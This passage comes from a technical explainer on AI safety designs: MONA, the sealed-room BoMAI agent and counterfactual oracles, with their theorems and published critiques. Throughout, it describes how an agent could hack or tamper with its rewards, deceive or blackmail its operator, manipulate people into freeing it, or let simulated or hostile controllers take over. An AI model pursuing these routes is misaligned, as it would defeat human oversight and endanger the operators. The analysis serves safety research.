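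MONA does not rule out multi-step hacks either, because a system may stumble on the first step of one if that step looks good by itself. The MONA paper describes this as much less dangerous than a deliberate search for such strategies. The evidence is also limited in scale, since the two language-model tasks have only two steps per episode.

MONA can reduce performance. If the approval equals the true future value of each action under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the future value under an expert's policy, the system does at least as well as the expert. In general, though, MONA can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. The experiments provide little evidence of how large this loss of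 performance is, because in all three environments the extra reward under ordinary training came from cheating. The grid task gives some indication of the effect of poor foresight. As the experimenters added random noise to the approval, the system needed a longer horizon to perform well, which also made blocking the camera more likely. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose reward hacks they still expected developers to notice and correct.

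## A sealed room and a one-episode horizon: Boxed Myopic AI

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), the sealed-room agent mentioned earlier, is a theoretical design for a reinforcement learner of at least human ability. Cohen and colleagues proposed it because a capable enough learner could maximise its reward by taking control of whoever or whatever provides that reward. They argue that AIXI, Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, would do this if it found a way.

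### The room and the door

Each episode has m steps. In each step, the agent's action is a short text on a screen, and a human operator types back another short text and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator sits in the room with the computer, which has no connection to the outside. An episode runs as follows:

1. An operator starts the episode, and the door locks.
2. The agent and the operator exchange texts, and the operator enters a reward in each step.
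3. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer first fills all remaining steps with empty texts and rewards of 0. Only then does the door open.
4. The operator leaves, and the outside world carries on until someone starts the next episode.

A time limit ensures that every episode ends. The operator is there to judge the AI's work, not as a safety measure. An automatic grader would be enough for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write a program that judges, say, a research proposal.

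Suppose an episode has 20 steps, each with a reward of at most 1. After step 8, the agent persuades the operator to leave the room and send a message that will eventually give the agent control of its own rewards. The agent has earned at most 8 by then, and it gets nothing for the other 12 steps. An agent that also counted rewards from the next 1,000 episodes might accept that loss for a chance of 20,000. BoMAI counts only rewards from the current episode, which are final before the message has any effect. It gains nothing from the message even if the operator stays until the episode ends and sends it afterwards.

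More generally, an action can affect the outside world only after the door opens, and by then the agent has received every reward it is trying to maximise. Cohen and colleagues call an agent unambitious if it has no incentive to affect the outside world in any particular way. The agent's learnt world-model must also reflect that outside effects come too late to change its rewards, and they add a memory penalty and a fifth theorem to address this.

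### How the agent plans, and when the mentor takes over

BoMAI keeps one list of world-models and another of policies that a human mentor might follow. The mentor is a different person from the operator. For each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. Find ν̂, the world-model with the most posterior weight.
2. Compute π*, the policy with the highest expected reward for this episode according to ν̂.
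3. Compute IG, the expected information gain from an episode in which the mentor chooses the actions.
4. With probability p = min(1, η · IG), let the mentor choose every action in the episode. Otherwise follow π*.
5. Update the weights of the world-models and, if the mentor led the episode, the weights of the mentor policies.

The developers choose the positive constant η. IG is the KL divergence between the weights after a mentor-led episode and the current weights, averaged over what the agent's mixture predicts might happen in such an episode.

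In the earlier lever example, one lever gives a reward and the other permanently breaks the environment. Suppose the agent thinks each lever is equally likely to be the good one and, independently, equally likely to be the one the mentor would pull. A mentor-led episode reveals both, so IG = 2 ln 2 = 1.39 nats. Under this rule, with η = 1, the mentor is certain to lead the first episode. If the mentor knows the good lever, the agent learns it without breaking anything, and IG drops to zero. With η = 0.5, the mentor leads with probability 0.69. Otherwise the agent pulls a lever blindly, so the overall chance of breaking the environment is about 15%.

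### The four theorems on learning

The theorems assume that the true world-model μ and the mentor's true policy H are on the agent's lists, with prior weights w(world) and w(mentor). They also assume that the prior has finite entropy, Ent(w), which is the average of ln(1/weight) over all pairs of a world-model and a mentor policy, with each pair counted in proportion to its weight. Lists of all computable hypotheses would contain the truth, but no computer could run an agent that used them.

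None of the four theorems relies on the room being sealed. They describe what the agent learns, so they would hold for the same algorithm on an open network. The room affects what the agent has a reason to do.

Theorem 1 limits the mentor's involvement. If p_i is the probability that the mentor leads episode i, then

E[Σ p_i²] ≤ η · Ent(w) / (w(mentor) · w(world)).

The proof compares the information the agent gains with the information there is to gain. Under the agent's own mixture, the expected gain in episode i is at least p_i · IG, because the mentor leads with probability p_i. Since p_i is at most η · IG, the expected gain is at least p_i²/η. For any one hypothesis, the logarithms of the ratios between its successive weights add up to ln(final weight/prior weight), which is at most ln(1/prior weight). The expected total gain is therefore at most Ent(w), so the expected sum of p_i² under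 the mixture is at most η · Ent(w). The true pair of hypotheses has a share of w(mentor) · w(world) in this mixture, and every other pair contributes zero or more, so dividing by that share gives the bound. Therefore p_i tends to zero with probability 1.

Theorem 2 concerns predictions about the mentor. Let P(h | ν, π) be the probability, given the past, that the next episode takes the course h when world-model ν supplies the observations and rewards and policy π the actions. With probability 1, as the number of episodes grows,

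max over h of |P(h | μ, H) − P(h | ν̂, H)| → 0.

So the agent's chosen world-model eventually predicts correctly what would happen if the mentor took over, even though the mentor takes over less and less often. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* had to keep trying an alternative at a fixed minimum rate to learn about it. BoMAI's exploration rate can fall to zero because it depends on how much there is left to learn.

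For the proof, suppose that the two probabilities of some course h differ by at least ε. At least one of them is then ε or more, so the agent's mixture gives h a probability of at least z · ε, where z is the lowest weight that the true pair ever has. If h happened, it would change the weight of μ or ν̂ by a certain minimum amount. Cohen and colleagues work out that

IG ≥ ½ · z³ · ε · (1 − √(1 − ε))².

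z is above zero with probability 1, by the martingale argument from the background section. If errors of size ε kept recurring, p_i would therefore keep returning to some fixed positive level, and the sum in Theorem 1 would be infinite.

Theorem 3 is the same statement for the agent's own plan:

max over h of |P(h | μ, π*) − P(h | ν̂, π*)| → 0.

The argument rests on a result in Hutter's *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) that the hypothesis with the most weight makes forecasts of the entire future that converge to the truth. A hypothesis eventually loses the top position if its likelihood shrinks to zero relative to the truth's; otherwise, its forecasts converge to the true ones. To apply this to BoMAI, Cohen and colleagues imagine an observer who predicts the whole interaction using the same weights. The observer's forecasts converge for BoMAI's actual behaviour, which includes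 the mentor-led episodes. Once p_i stays below one half, errors about π* are at most twice the observer's errors, so they also go to zero.

Theorem 4 compares rewards. With V(ν, π) for the expected reward in the coming episode, it states that, with probability 1,

lim inf [V(μ, BoMAI) − V(μ, H)] ≥ 0.

In other words, for any margin, BoMAI's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. The proof is a chain:

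V(μ, π*) ≈ V(ν̂, π*) ≥ V(ν̂, H) ≈ V(μ, H).

Theorem 3 gives the first approximation, and Theorem 2 gives the last. The inequality holds because π* is the best policy according to ν̂. If each approximation is off by at most 1 point, π* earns at most 2 points less than the mentor would.

Theorem 2 is essential here. Hutter warns that following the policy with the highest estimated value is often a bad idea, because that policy doesn't explore properly. Without a mentor, the agent could get stuck like the system in the bank example that always announced 0.1.

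Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI will do far better than its human mentor, because no person learns everything they could from what they observe. Once people are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, they can dismiss the mentor, but BoMAI is then no longer guaranteed to keep improving.

### The price compared with passive prediction

If the two weights multiply to 2^−20, the entropy is 20 nats, and η = 1, then the bound in Theorem 1 is 20 × 2^20, or about 21 million. The mixture bound for the same weight is 13.9 nats. Theorem 1 limits squared probabilities and the mixture bound limits prediction error, so only their growth is comparable. If the truth took another 10 bits to describe, the mixture bound would rise to 20.8 nats and the bound in Theorem 1 to about 21 billion.

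The mixture bound grows so slowly because its proof takes a logarithm. The proof of Theorem 1 instead divides an average by the weight of the true hypothesis, which introduces a factor of 1/w, as with posterior sampling. Averaged over the prior, the sum of squares is at most 20, so the hypotheses under which it would exceed 2,000 have a combined weight of at most 1%. But the true hypothesis could be one of them.

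The bound also doesn't limit the total number of mentor-led episodes. If p_i were 1/i, the squares would add up to only 1.64, but the expected number of mentor-led episodes would grow without limit. Over N episodes, the expected number is at most √(21 million × N). For a trillion episodes, this is 4.6 billion, or about half a percent of them.

The actual total can be much lower than the bound. In the earlier example, 2^20 hypotheses have equal weight, one is true, and each of the others fails in a different round. If each round is an episode and the agent already knows the mentor's policy, the bound is 14.5 million. With k hypotheses left, IG is the entropy of an event with probability 1/k, and the squares of these values add up to about 4. The mentor leads only about 110 of the million episodes. In the worst case, however, the agent plans each of the other episodes with a hypothesis that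 fails in that episode.

This happens because BoMAI uses one world-model at a time. Poland and Hutter (2005) studied such predictors in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*. They mostly measure error by the squared differences between predicted and true probabilities, since the expected KL error, measured in nats, can be infinite. For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival hypothesis, with equal weight, is that it always lands tails. If the first toss is tails, the rival then has more weight and gives heads a probability of zero, so the expected KL error is infinite. The weighted mixture of both hypotheses gives heads a probability of 1/6, an error of 0.29 nats.

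Poland and Hutter prove that the total expected squared error is at most 21/w for the heaviest hypothesis, or about 22 million when w = 2^−20. The corresponding bound for the mixture is ln(1/w). Apart from the constant factor, the 21/w bound can't be improved in general. In one example, a fair coin has N rivals of equal weight whose probabilities of heads are 1/2 + 1/4, 1/2 + 1/8 and so on. The total squared error of the heaviest hypothesis is then at least (N − 4)/84, or about 12,500 for N = 2^20. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* also finds that the bound, which is exponentially worse than the mixture's, can't be improved much in general.

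The errors in the coin example are small and spread over an enormous number of tosses, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable in practice. They consider it critical when errors stay large for about 1/w steps, which can happen when each false hypothesis fails in a different round. Hutter mentions a practical reason for using a single model anyway. If all the hypotheses are MDPs, the one with the most weight is also an MDP and therefore tractable, whereas their mixture is much harder to work with.

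The limit on errors is weakest for predictions about the mentor. The weight z starts at 2^−20 and never rises above that. Even if it never falls, the inequality in the proof of Theorem 2 guarantees only that an error of 0.1 raises p_i to about 10^−22. Theorem 1 then allows about 10^51 episodes with such errors. The table compares upper limits on the number of episodes in which the forecast probability of some course of events is wrong by at least 0.1, for a true hypothesis with weight 2^−20.

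| Forecast | Actions | Limit on episodes | Growth with the weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Agent's own | 690 | ln(1/w) |
| Heaviest world-model | Agent's own | 2.2 billion | 1/w |
| Heaviest world-model | Mentor's | 10^51 at best | 1/w^7 at best |

The last figure comes from a series of conservative inequalities, and nobody has shown that so many errors can occur. Doubling η would halve the figure but also double the bound on the mentor's involvement.

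### Before convergence

Theorems 2 to 4 describe behavior in the limit, so they guarantee nothing about any particular episode, such as the hundredth. Cohen and colleagues offer an informal argument, which they call hand-waving, for the period before convergence. They expect the agent to learn quickly that rewards stop once the door opens, which the mentor can demonstrate in mentor-led episodes. This knowledge is enough to make plans for the outside world useless to the agent. Since the agent never observes the outside world directly, they expect it to learn this about the door long before it could make such plans.

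This order of learning is plausible because the fact about the door is simple and every early exit confirms it. But the order also depends on the prior and on what the operator types. For instance, an operator who wants help with cancer research has to tell the agent a lot about the world.

The lack of resets leaves another gap in Theorem 4. The theorem compares the agent with a mentor who takes over now, after everything the agent has already done. If the agent breaks the environment in the lever example, it matches the mentor in every later episode, because the mentor would earn no reward either. Ordinary regret has the same defect when the opponent is adaptive. BoMAI's only protection against such lasting damage is that the mentor is likely to lead the early episodes, when there is most to learn.

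### Deceiving or blackmailing the operator

The agent's reward depends on the operator's judgement. An operator who asks for the solution to a problem will reward a convincing answer, and correctness affects the reward only as far as the operator can recognise it. Theorem 4 therefore guarantees rewards at least as high as the mentor's, but it does not guarantee that any particular share of the answers will be correct.

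Cohen and colleagues reply that this kind of deception isn't dangerous, so people can keep adjusting the procedure until it works. In their example, someone eventually finds a fault in one of BoMAI's solutions. By then a team of operators understands the problem better. They ask for a new proposal, and in the next episode they ask for the best argument that it will fail. If the argument convinces them, they are better prepared to judge the next proposal, and so on.

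The reply assumes that someone finds the fault before it causes serious harm. Operators carry the answers out of the room, so a faulty reactor design could injure people even though the agent gains nothing from it. In every episode, the procedure also rewards the agent for being convincing, so a false objection to a sound proposal may earn as much reward as a valid objection.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it is indifferent to the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that the threat is hardly credible, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the room. They add that if the agent does make threats, an existential catastrophe is probably not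 the most credible threat it could make.

The first reply is good if the operator recognises the threat and stays calm. It is weaker if the operator might carry out the agent's plan unknowingly, a possibility Cohen and colleagues mention. Such an operator doesn't know which actions to avoid, and can't avoid acting altogether because they have to go home and talk to people.

### The 2021 version

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) keeps the room, the algorithm and the four theorems, but completes the prior. The original paper specified only part of the prior and required the rest to have finite entropy. Without that requirement, the bound in Theorem 1 could be infinite, because some weights, such as those proportional to 1/(n · (ln n)²) for n = 2, 3, …, have a finite sum but infinite entropy. The new version gives a full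 formula for the weights of the world-models, including the memory penalty, and proves that their entropy is finite. It still assumes finite entropy for the mentor policies.

The 2021 paper also describes two variants meant to produce correct answers instead of merely convincing ones, though it proves no theorems about them. In the first, two agents debate a yes-or-no question inside the room. One gets a reward if the operator decides on yes, the other if the operator decides on no, and both lose if the door opens early. The hope is that false arguments rarely succeed when a capable opponent is looking for flaws in them.

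The second variant has no rewards. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability c that it will happen. The agent sees a log of which earlier events came true and predicts how the log will continue, assuming that its own actions don't affect the log. It then chooses its texts to maximise the expected score, which is ln c if the event happens and ln(1 − c) if it doesn't. If the agent gives an event a probability of 0.9, moving the operator from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the expected score from −0.69 to −0.33, but moving the operator further, to 0.99, lowers it to −0.47. The agent therefore does best when the operator enters the same probability that the agent predicts.

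The assumption about the log removes any reason to manipulate the events, but it can be false, because operators leave the room and act on what they have read. This variant still needs the room because, as Cohen and colleagues note, the agent would otherwise have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

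## Hypotheses that look beyond the box

An agent in a perfectly sealed room may still plan as if the room were not sealed. BoMAI plans with a learnt world-model, and the model with the most weight may be one in which events outside the room still affect the reward.

### Rewards that someone could change later

When the operator types a reward, the computer stores it in memory. Cohen and colleagues point out that two kinds of world-model can describe this process. In an honest model, the reward is the number the operator types, while in a memory-tampering model, it is the number the memory finally holds, after any changes by people outside. If nobody has ever changed the memory, both models give the same probability to all the data recorded so far.

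The two models lead to different plans, however. Suppose the agent can earn 18 of 20 points by ordinary work. It could also add a message that has a 10% chance of leading the operator, after the episode, to start a process that changes all 20 stored rewards to 1. In the honest model, the message adds nothing. In the memory-tampering model, it raises the expected reward to 18.2, so the best plan includes it.

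The mixture bound can't rule out the memory-tampering model, because it limits errors only on the histories that occur. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, this model and the one it competes with make the same forecasts, so the ratio of their weights stays at its prior value.

### A prior that charges for memory

Since the data can't decide between the two models, Cohen and colleagues let the prior decide. They represent each world-model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Their version has five tapes and alternates between two phases:

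| Tape | During an episode | Between episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Supplies one action per step | The next action starts a new episode |
| Random bits | Available | Available |
| Output (observations and rewards) | Available | Locked |
| Short work tape with ℓ cells | Available | Available |
| Unlimited work tape | Locked | Available |

During an episode, an honest model can run on a short tape because it only has to track the room, which has a limited number of possible states. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape to compute what the operator does outside and how the world changes. A memory-tampering model can't postpone this work, because the machine must write the rewards before the episode ends. If those rewards depend on what people outside will do later, the model has to predict that on the short tape too.

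The prior weight of a world-model is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of cells the model needs and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. With β = 1/2, a memory-tampering model that needs 10 more cells than an otherwise similar honest model has 1/1,024 of the honest model's weight.

A machine can also store information in its internal states. In the 2021 version, Cohen and colleagues therefore measure memory as ℓ + log₂ S, where S is the number of internal states. Doubling the number of states increases this measure as much as adding one cell. The full weight is proportional to β^(ℓ + log₂ S)/(S² · N), where N is the number of machines with S states.

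### Lemma 1 and the cost of the penalty

By Lemma 1, BoMAI eventually stops choosing models that use more memory than the true world-model μ, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. This holds whatever policy produces the data.

The proof merges all over-large models into a single model, ρ, whose weight is the sum of theirs. Suppose μ starts with more than c times the weight of ρ. BoMAI can then choose an over-large model only if the data are more than c times as likely under ρ as under μ. By the martingale argument, the chance that this happens infinitely often is at most 1/c, or 1% for c = 100. Ville's inequality gives the same limit for the chance that BoMAI ever chooses an over-large model.

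The required β depends on the true model. Suppose the program for μ has a share of 2^−20 of the weight of all programs with the same tape length. Its weight is then proportional to 2^−20 · β^ℓ, and that of all over-large models together to β^(ℓ+1)/(1 − β). The ratio is

2^−20 · (1 − β)/β,

which exceeds 100 only if β is below about one in 105 million.

Such a small β also heavily penalizes the true model, μ, for its own memory. Each cell adds about 18.5 nats to the mixture bound, so if μ needs 1,000 cells, the bound rises from 13.9 to about 18,500 nats. BoMAI follows the model with the greatest weight, and the error bounds for doing so grow like 1/w, which here has about 8,000 digits. An accurate model of a room with a person in it would need far more than 1,000 cells, which hold only 125 bytes.

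The penalty also delays learning. A model with one extra cell has to predict better by a total of 18.5 nats before it can overtake a smaller one. If it gains 0.01 nats per episode, this takes about 1,850 episodes.

Nobody can calculate the right β, because nobody knows the weight of the true program. This problem came up when Michael Cohen presented BoMAI in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), an online post that offered prizes for good criticism. The prior then penalised computation time instead of memory, but β played the same role. Wei Dai objected that finding a suitable β by trial and error wouldn't be safe. Cohen suggested starting with a small β and raising it, since too small a β should make the agent useless rather than dangerous. But the agent's record wouldn't show when β had become too large, because a memory-tampering model and an honest one predict that record equally well.

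### Benign world-models and Theorem 5

Lemma 1 only excludes models by size. To connect size with safety, Cohen and colleagues define which world-models are safe to plan with. They can't simply require that the rewards in a model have no causes outside the room, because a model's outputs are numbers and not events in the world. Instead, they compare these numbers with real events:

- A feature is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the real world, such as the reward that the operator last typed.
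- A world-model models a feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, its rewards have the same distribution as the feature would have in reality. Maximising reward in the model then amounts to maximising the feature in reality.
- A world-model is benign if it models a feature that doesn't depend causally on outside events that themselves depend on actions in the same episode.

The typed reward meets this condition, but the final content of the memory doesn't, because an action could lead the operator to change it. A model that matches no recognisable feature also counts as non-benign.

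Taken literally, the definition of "benign" seems too broad. Whether the screen shows a message that will lead to tampering is a fact about the present, and no later outside event causes it. A world-model that rewards such messages would therefore count as benign, even though an agent that planned with it would send them. The definition is presumably meant to exclude such contrived features, but none of its conditions do.

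The argument also needs the Space Requirements Assumption, which states that, with probability 1, every sufficiently accurate non-benign model uses more memory than μ. The accuracy condition is strong because it requires the model's probability for any event in the entire future, under the agent's policy, to be within a small ε of the true one.

Theorem 5 then follows. With probability 1, BoMAI's chosen world-model eventually becomes accurate in this sense and stays so. By the assumption, any such accurate model that is non-benign must be over-large. For c = 100, Lemma 1 gives a probability above 99% that BoMAI eventually stops choosing over-large models. So with a probability above 99%, every world-model it uses after some episode is benign, and this probability approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

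### Does modelling the outside world take more memory?

The intuition behind the assumption is that an accurate model has to track the room anyway, so also tracking the outside world must take extra memory. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning with a public leaderboard. For each of 10 environments, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. They used the width of the network's widest hidden layer as a measure of memory, and the number of variables in the environment's state as a measure of the environment's size. The width was between 8 and 24 units in environments with two to four variables, and 400 and 1,600 units in the two environments with 24 variables.

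This is weak evidence, and Cohen and colleagues don't claim that it settles the matter. People who enter a leaderboard have little reason to make their networks as small as possible. The two largest environments have the same number of variables, but one network is four times as wide as the other. More importantly, the environments are unrelated, whereas the assumption is about a room and the same room plus its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues say the next step is to compare environments nested in this way, but they found no data for it.

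Even a reliable trend wouldn't be enough, because a single small, accurate, non-benign model would break the assumption. Such a model could save memory by reusing its simulation of the operator. David Krueger won one of Cohen's prizes for suggesting that a world-model might reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. An accurate model of the operator includes what the operator expects to happen outside, so basing rewards on those expectations might take little extra memory.

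A world-model could also do most of its computation between episodes. It could use the unlimited tape to search for a message that would lead to tampering, then copy only a 100-bit description of that message to the short tape. This would use roughly 100 extra cells on the short tape, instead of the space needed to simulate the whole outside world. Christiano found a similar loophole in the earlier version, where a world-model could avoid most of the time penalty by looking up precomputed predictions in a table.

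The penalty could still exclude the model with 100 extra cells if the two models were otherwise identical. But a non-benign model only has to be accurate for the actions the agent actually takes, while μ is accurate for every possible sequence of actions. If the non-benign model saves 200 cells by leaving out the operator's reactions to texts the agent never writes, it is smaller than μ, and Lemma 1 doesn't exclude it. The papers assume that no such model exists, without proving it.

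### Whether the theorem needs the penalty

Christiano doubted that Cohen needed any special treatment of memory to prove his theorem. He argued that a memory-tampering model leads to harm only if the agent acts on it, and the model's predictions then differ from those of the honest model. Each failed attempt lowers the model's weight, so the agent can make only finitely many attempts, which is enough for a theorem about the limit. Cohen replied that he wanted a result that doesn't rely on dangerous behaviour along the way. In his design, predictions about tampering become harmless without anyone testing them.

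Christiano's argument also requires the attempts to fail. A successful attempt would put altered rewards into the agent's record, which would favour the memory-tampering model. Cohen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer.

Christiano added that many things similar to memory could cause the same problem. Another commenter gave the example of an agent that arranges many further runs of its current episode, most with high rewards, to make it more likely that the present run is one of the high-reward runs. Cohen agreed that one could construct a world-model in which the reward goes to a randomly chosen copy of the agent. He noted that the agent would still have to get the operator to leave the room, and that the data would rule the model out if two copies ever received different rewards.

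Cohen also acknowledged that there may be a period in which the chosen world-model is neither accurate nor benign. He argued that the agent could be dangerous in this period only by being confused, as a self-driving car can be. He couldn't think of a plausible world-model that would be dangerous then, but he gave little weight to that because he had taken months to notice the memory-tampering model.

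Alex Turner raised a similar ambiguity in a comment on Wei Dai's post about counterfactual oracles. When an automatic grader compares answers with correct labels, a trained system might minimise the true distance between its answer and the label, or the number that the grading computer reports. Both goals produce the same behaviour in training unless the system tampers with the grader. Christiano answered that gradient descent doesn't optimise for tampering, so the question is what goal the trained system ends up with. Dai then pointed out that even the true distance is a risky goal, because a system could reduce it by changing the label. He concluded that training would have to produce a system that acts as if it had no influence on the label, even if it does, and he called this a rather unnatural kind of agent.

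### Simulators and future controllers

A hypothesis can also describe a world whose inhabitants control the predictor's data. Christiano had already written about this problem for priors that favour short programs, and he, Dai and Cohen discussed it under Cohen's post. In Cohen's version, a program simulates a simple world in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants discover that part of their world serves as the program's output. They use it to send accurate predictions about our world until the predictor relies on them, and then send whatever helps them take control of our world.

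Such a program could be shorter than one that predicts the same data directly. Dai compared this to programming a robot to leave a planet that has no technology and reach another star. A program that spelled out the solution to every problem along the way would be very long, while a general intelligence with a reason to travel could solve the problems as they arose. Similarly, a few simple laws of physics may take fewer bits to specify than a good method for predicting a human operator, and the inhabitants of a universe with those laws can invent the method themselves.

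Cohen expected that simulating a civilisation would take so much computation that the time penalty would exclude hypotheses that did this. Christiano and Dai thought a well-chosen program could avoid most of the extra time. Cohen estimated about a one-in-five chance that such hypotheses would dominate his original prior at some point, which he considered very high for practical purposes. The later memory penalty applies only within episodes, so a simulated world can develop on the unlimited tape without penalty, and only its predictions have to fit on the short tape.

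They also disagreed about whether following only the heaviest hypothesis helps. Cohen thought that in a mixture, a group of such hypotheses could take over with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total weight. If the system follows only the heaviest hypothesis, they can't combine their weights, so one of them has to be the heaviest by itself. Christiano didn't see why this would help, since his argument suggests that one of them would often be the simplest hypothesis.

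Wei Dai's post lists two problems of this kind. In "benign induction", a question-answering system concludes that it is probably in a simulation and that the people running the simulation will change the training signal at a certain point. It then gives the answer they would reward, even if it is actually in the real world and the answer helps them take over that world. In "reward takeover", the future controller of the training signal is on the real Earth, for example a hostile AI or an unfriendly government.

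Reward takeover is harder to rule out because a hypothesis that predicts it may be correct. If a hostile agent will control the training data, the true hypothesis includes this, so better prediction makes the problem worse.

Even a small probability of a takeover can change which answer a system gives. Suppose the future controller would score its preferred answer 1 and the honest answer 0. If the usual grader would do the reverse, a system that maximises its expected score picks the preferred answer only if it thinks a takeover is more likely than not. But if the usual grader would score the preferred answer only 0.01 lower than the honest one, a 1% chance of a takeover is enough for the system to pick it.

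### One deviation within the bound

The mixture bound allows a deviation at any time. Suppose the true hypothesis has weight 2^−20 and a simulation hypothesis has the rest. Their forecasts are identical until round T, when the simulation hypothesis assigns probability 1 to one outcome and the true hypothesis assigns probability 1 to another. The mixture gives the actual outcome a probability of 2^−20, an error of 13.9 nats. This equals the entire bound, and the simulation hypothesis has no weight afterwards. The calculation is the same whether T is 10 or 10 billion.

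Encoding the number 10 billion in a program would take about 33 bits, which would lower the program's prior weight. But a program doesn't need to encode the number if its simulated inhabitants wait until the stakes are high enough.

Resets provide no evidence against such hypotheses, because these hypotheses correctly predict every past episode, including the resets. Restoring the environment also does not affect who will control the training signal next year.

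Boxing limits what an answer can change during an episode, but someone could still take control between episodes. Theorem 5 does not rule out world-models that predict this. If a hostile government replaces the operator before episode 1,000, the rewards in that episode still come from inside the room and don't depend on outside effects of the agent's latest actions. A world-model that correctly predicts these rewards is benign by definition. Simulation hypotheses lose weight whenever they deviate and turn out to be wrong, but the theorem allows them to cause harm any finite number of times. Dai remarked that even one such episode could lead to disaster.

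Under counterfactual scoring, an answer can't earn a better score by helping a hostile agent gain control of the grader, because nobody reads the answer in a scored round. But Dai counts benign induction and reward takeover among the problems this method leaves unsolved. If the system expects someone to take control of the labels anyway, hiding its answer doesn't change which answer it expects to score best.

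## Scoring only the answers nobody reads: the counterfactual oracle

An AI system that can only answer questions still affects the world when people act on its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call such a system an oracle. They pessimistically assume that it maximises its reward, and that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release it, which would earn it the highest reward available. An oracle with ordinary rewards would give that answer. BoMAI's designers dealt with a similar problem by locking the reader in with the computer. The counterfactual oracle's readers don't need to be locked in, because it can earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads. The design still assumes that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers.

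### One round

A round runs as follows:

1. Someone asks for the value of a measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random event decides whether an erasure happens. The probability of erasure is small.
4. Without an erasure, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and the operators shut it down. Only then do people read the answer.
5. With an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic grader waits until the value of F is known and gives the oracle a reward for accuracy.

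The oracle has to answer without being able to tell whether an erasure will happen. If it could tell that people would read an answer, it would have no incentive to give a good one, because any answer would score 0.

The grader must be able to measure F without using the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure, when nobody knows what the oracle predicted. One erasure can cover many questions, in which case the reward is the sum of their scores.

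### Why the best answer is a forecast for the unread world

The grader uses a proper scoring rule, which is a function S(F, o) whose expected value is highest when o is the expected value of F. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g gives one:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o).

If F has mean m, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o) · g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above its tangents except where they touch it, so the expected score is below g(m) for every answer except o = m. With g(o) = o², the score is 2oF − o², which equals F² − (F − o)². If the answer can't affect F, maximising the expected score is the same as minimising the expected squared error.

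Let E be the event of an erasure, and let I_E be 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. The oracle's reward is I_E · S(F, o), and its expected value is

P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E].

The answer doesn't affect P(E), so this factor is the same for every answer. After an erasure nobody reads the answer, so the distribution of F doesn't depend on it either. The oracle therefore faces an ordinary forecasting problem, and its best answer is

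o = E(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that would persuade people to release the oracle earns 0 when they read it, and after an erasure it scores only as well as it forecasts F. Making erasures rarer doesn't change which answer is best, though it leaves fewer rounds to learn from. The derivation also assumes that the answer can't corrupt the grader.

In the earlier bank example, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 both made themselves correct, and each had an average loss of 0.33 nats. Suppose the chance is 0.9 when depositors don't hear a forecast. In scored rounds, which depositors never see, a forecast of 0.9 still has an average loss of 0.33 nats, but a forecast of 0.1 has an average loss of 2.08. Training therefore favours the harmless forecast of 0.9, whereas before it favoured neither.

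The same method works for questions about which outcome is most likely. The oracle names an outcome x and gives a probability o for it, and the grader applies the scoring rule to a variable that is 1 if x happens and 0 otherwise. For any x, the best o is the true probability of x given an erasure, which earns g(o) on average. If g is increasing, the oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome. For example, if g(o) = o² and three outcomes have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, naming them earns expected scores of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 respectively.

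### A version without rewards, and one without real erasures

Paul Christiano asked whether the design needs a reward function at all, or whether a plain sequence predictor would do. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that a sequence predictor is enough. The predictor sees a history h of past observations and predictions. Whenever an erasure is about to hide its next prediction, a special message e appears at the end of the history. In every round, including those without an erasure, the predictor reports its best forecast of the next observation as if e had just appeared. If no information leaks out, then

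P(next observation | h, e, p) = P(next observation | h, e, p′)

for any two predictions p and p′. A Bayesian mixture can produce such forecasts directly, by adding e to the history before computing the next forecast.

Armstrong also suggests comparing the predictor's forecasts with and without e. The difference shows how far a published prediction could move the outcome. But the condition above concerns only the current prediction, so the effects of earlier published predictions remain.

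Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moves the erasures out of the real world. His oracle learns a model of the real world, then plans in an edited copy of that model in which people always see a blank screen. It picks the answer that would best predict events in the edited copy and displays it in the real world, so people can read every answer.

The drawback is that the training data contain no blank screens. The oracle has to forecast the result of an action it never takes, and the mixture bound doesn't cover such forecasts. Holtman notes that random erasures solve this problem by acting as exploration. As a substitute, he suggests records of rounds in which people received the answer to a different question, since they learned as little about the present question from that answer as they would have from a blank screen. This seems reasonable for unrelated questions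 but would be less reliable for, say, questions about two banks with the same depositors.

### The experiment with 26 companies

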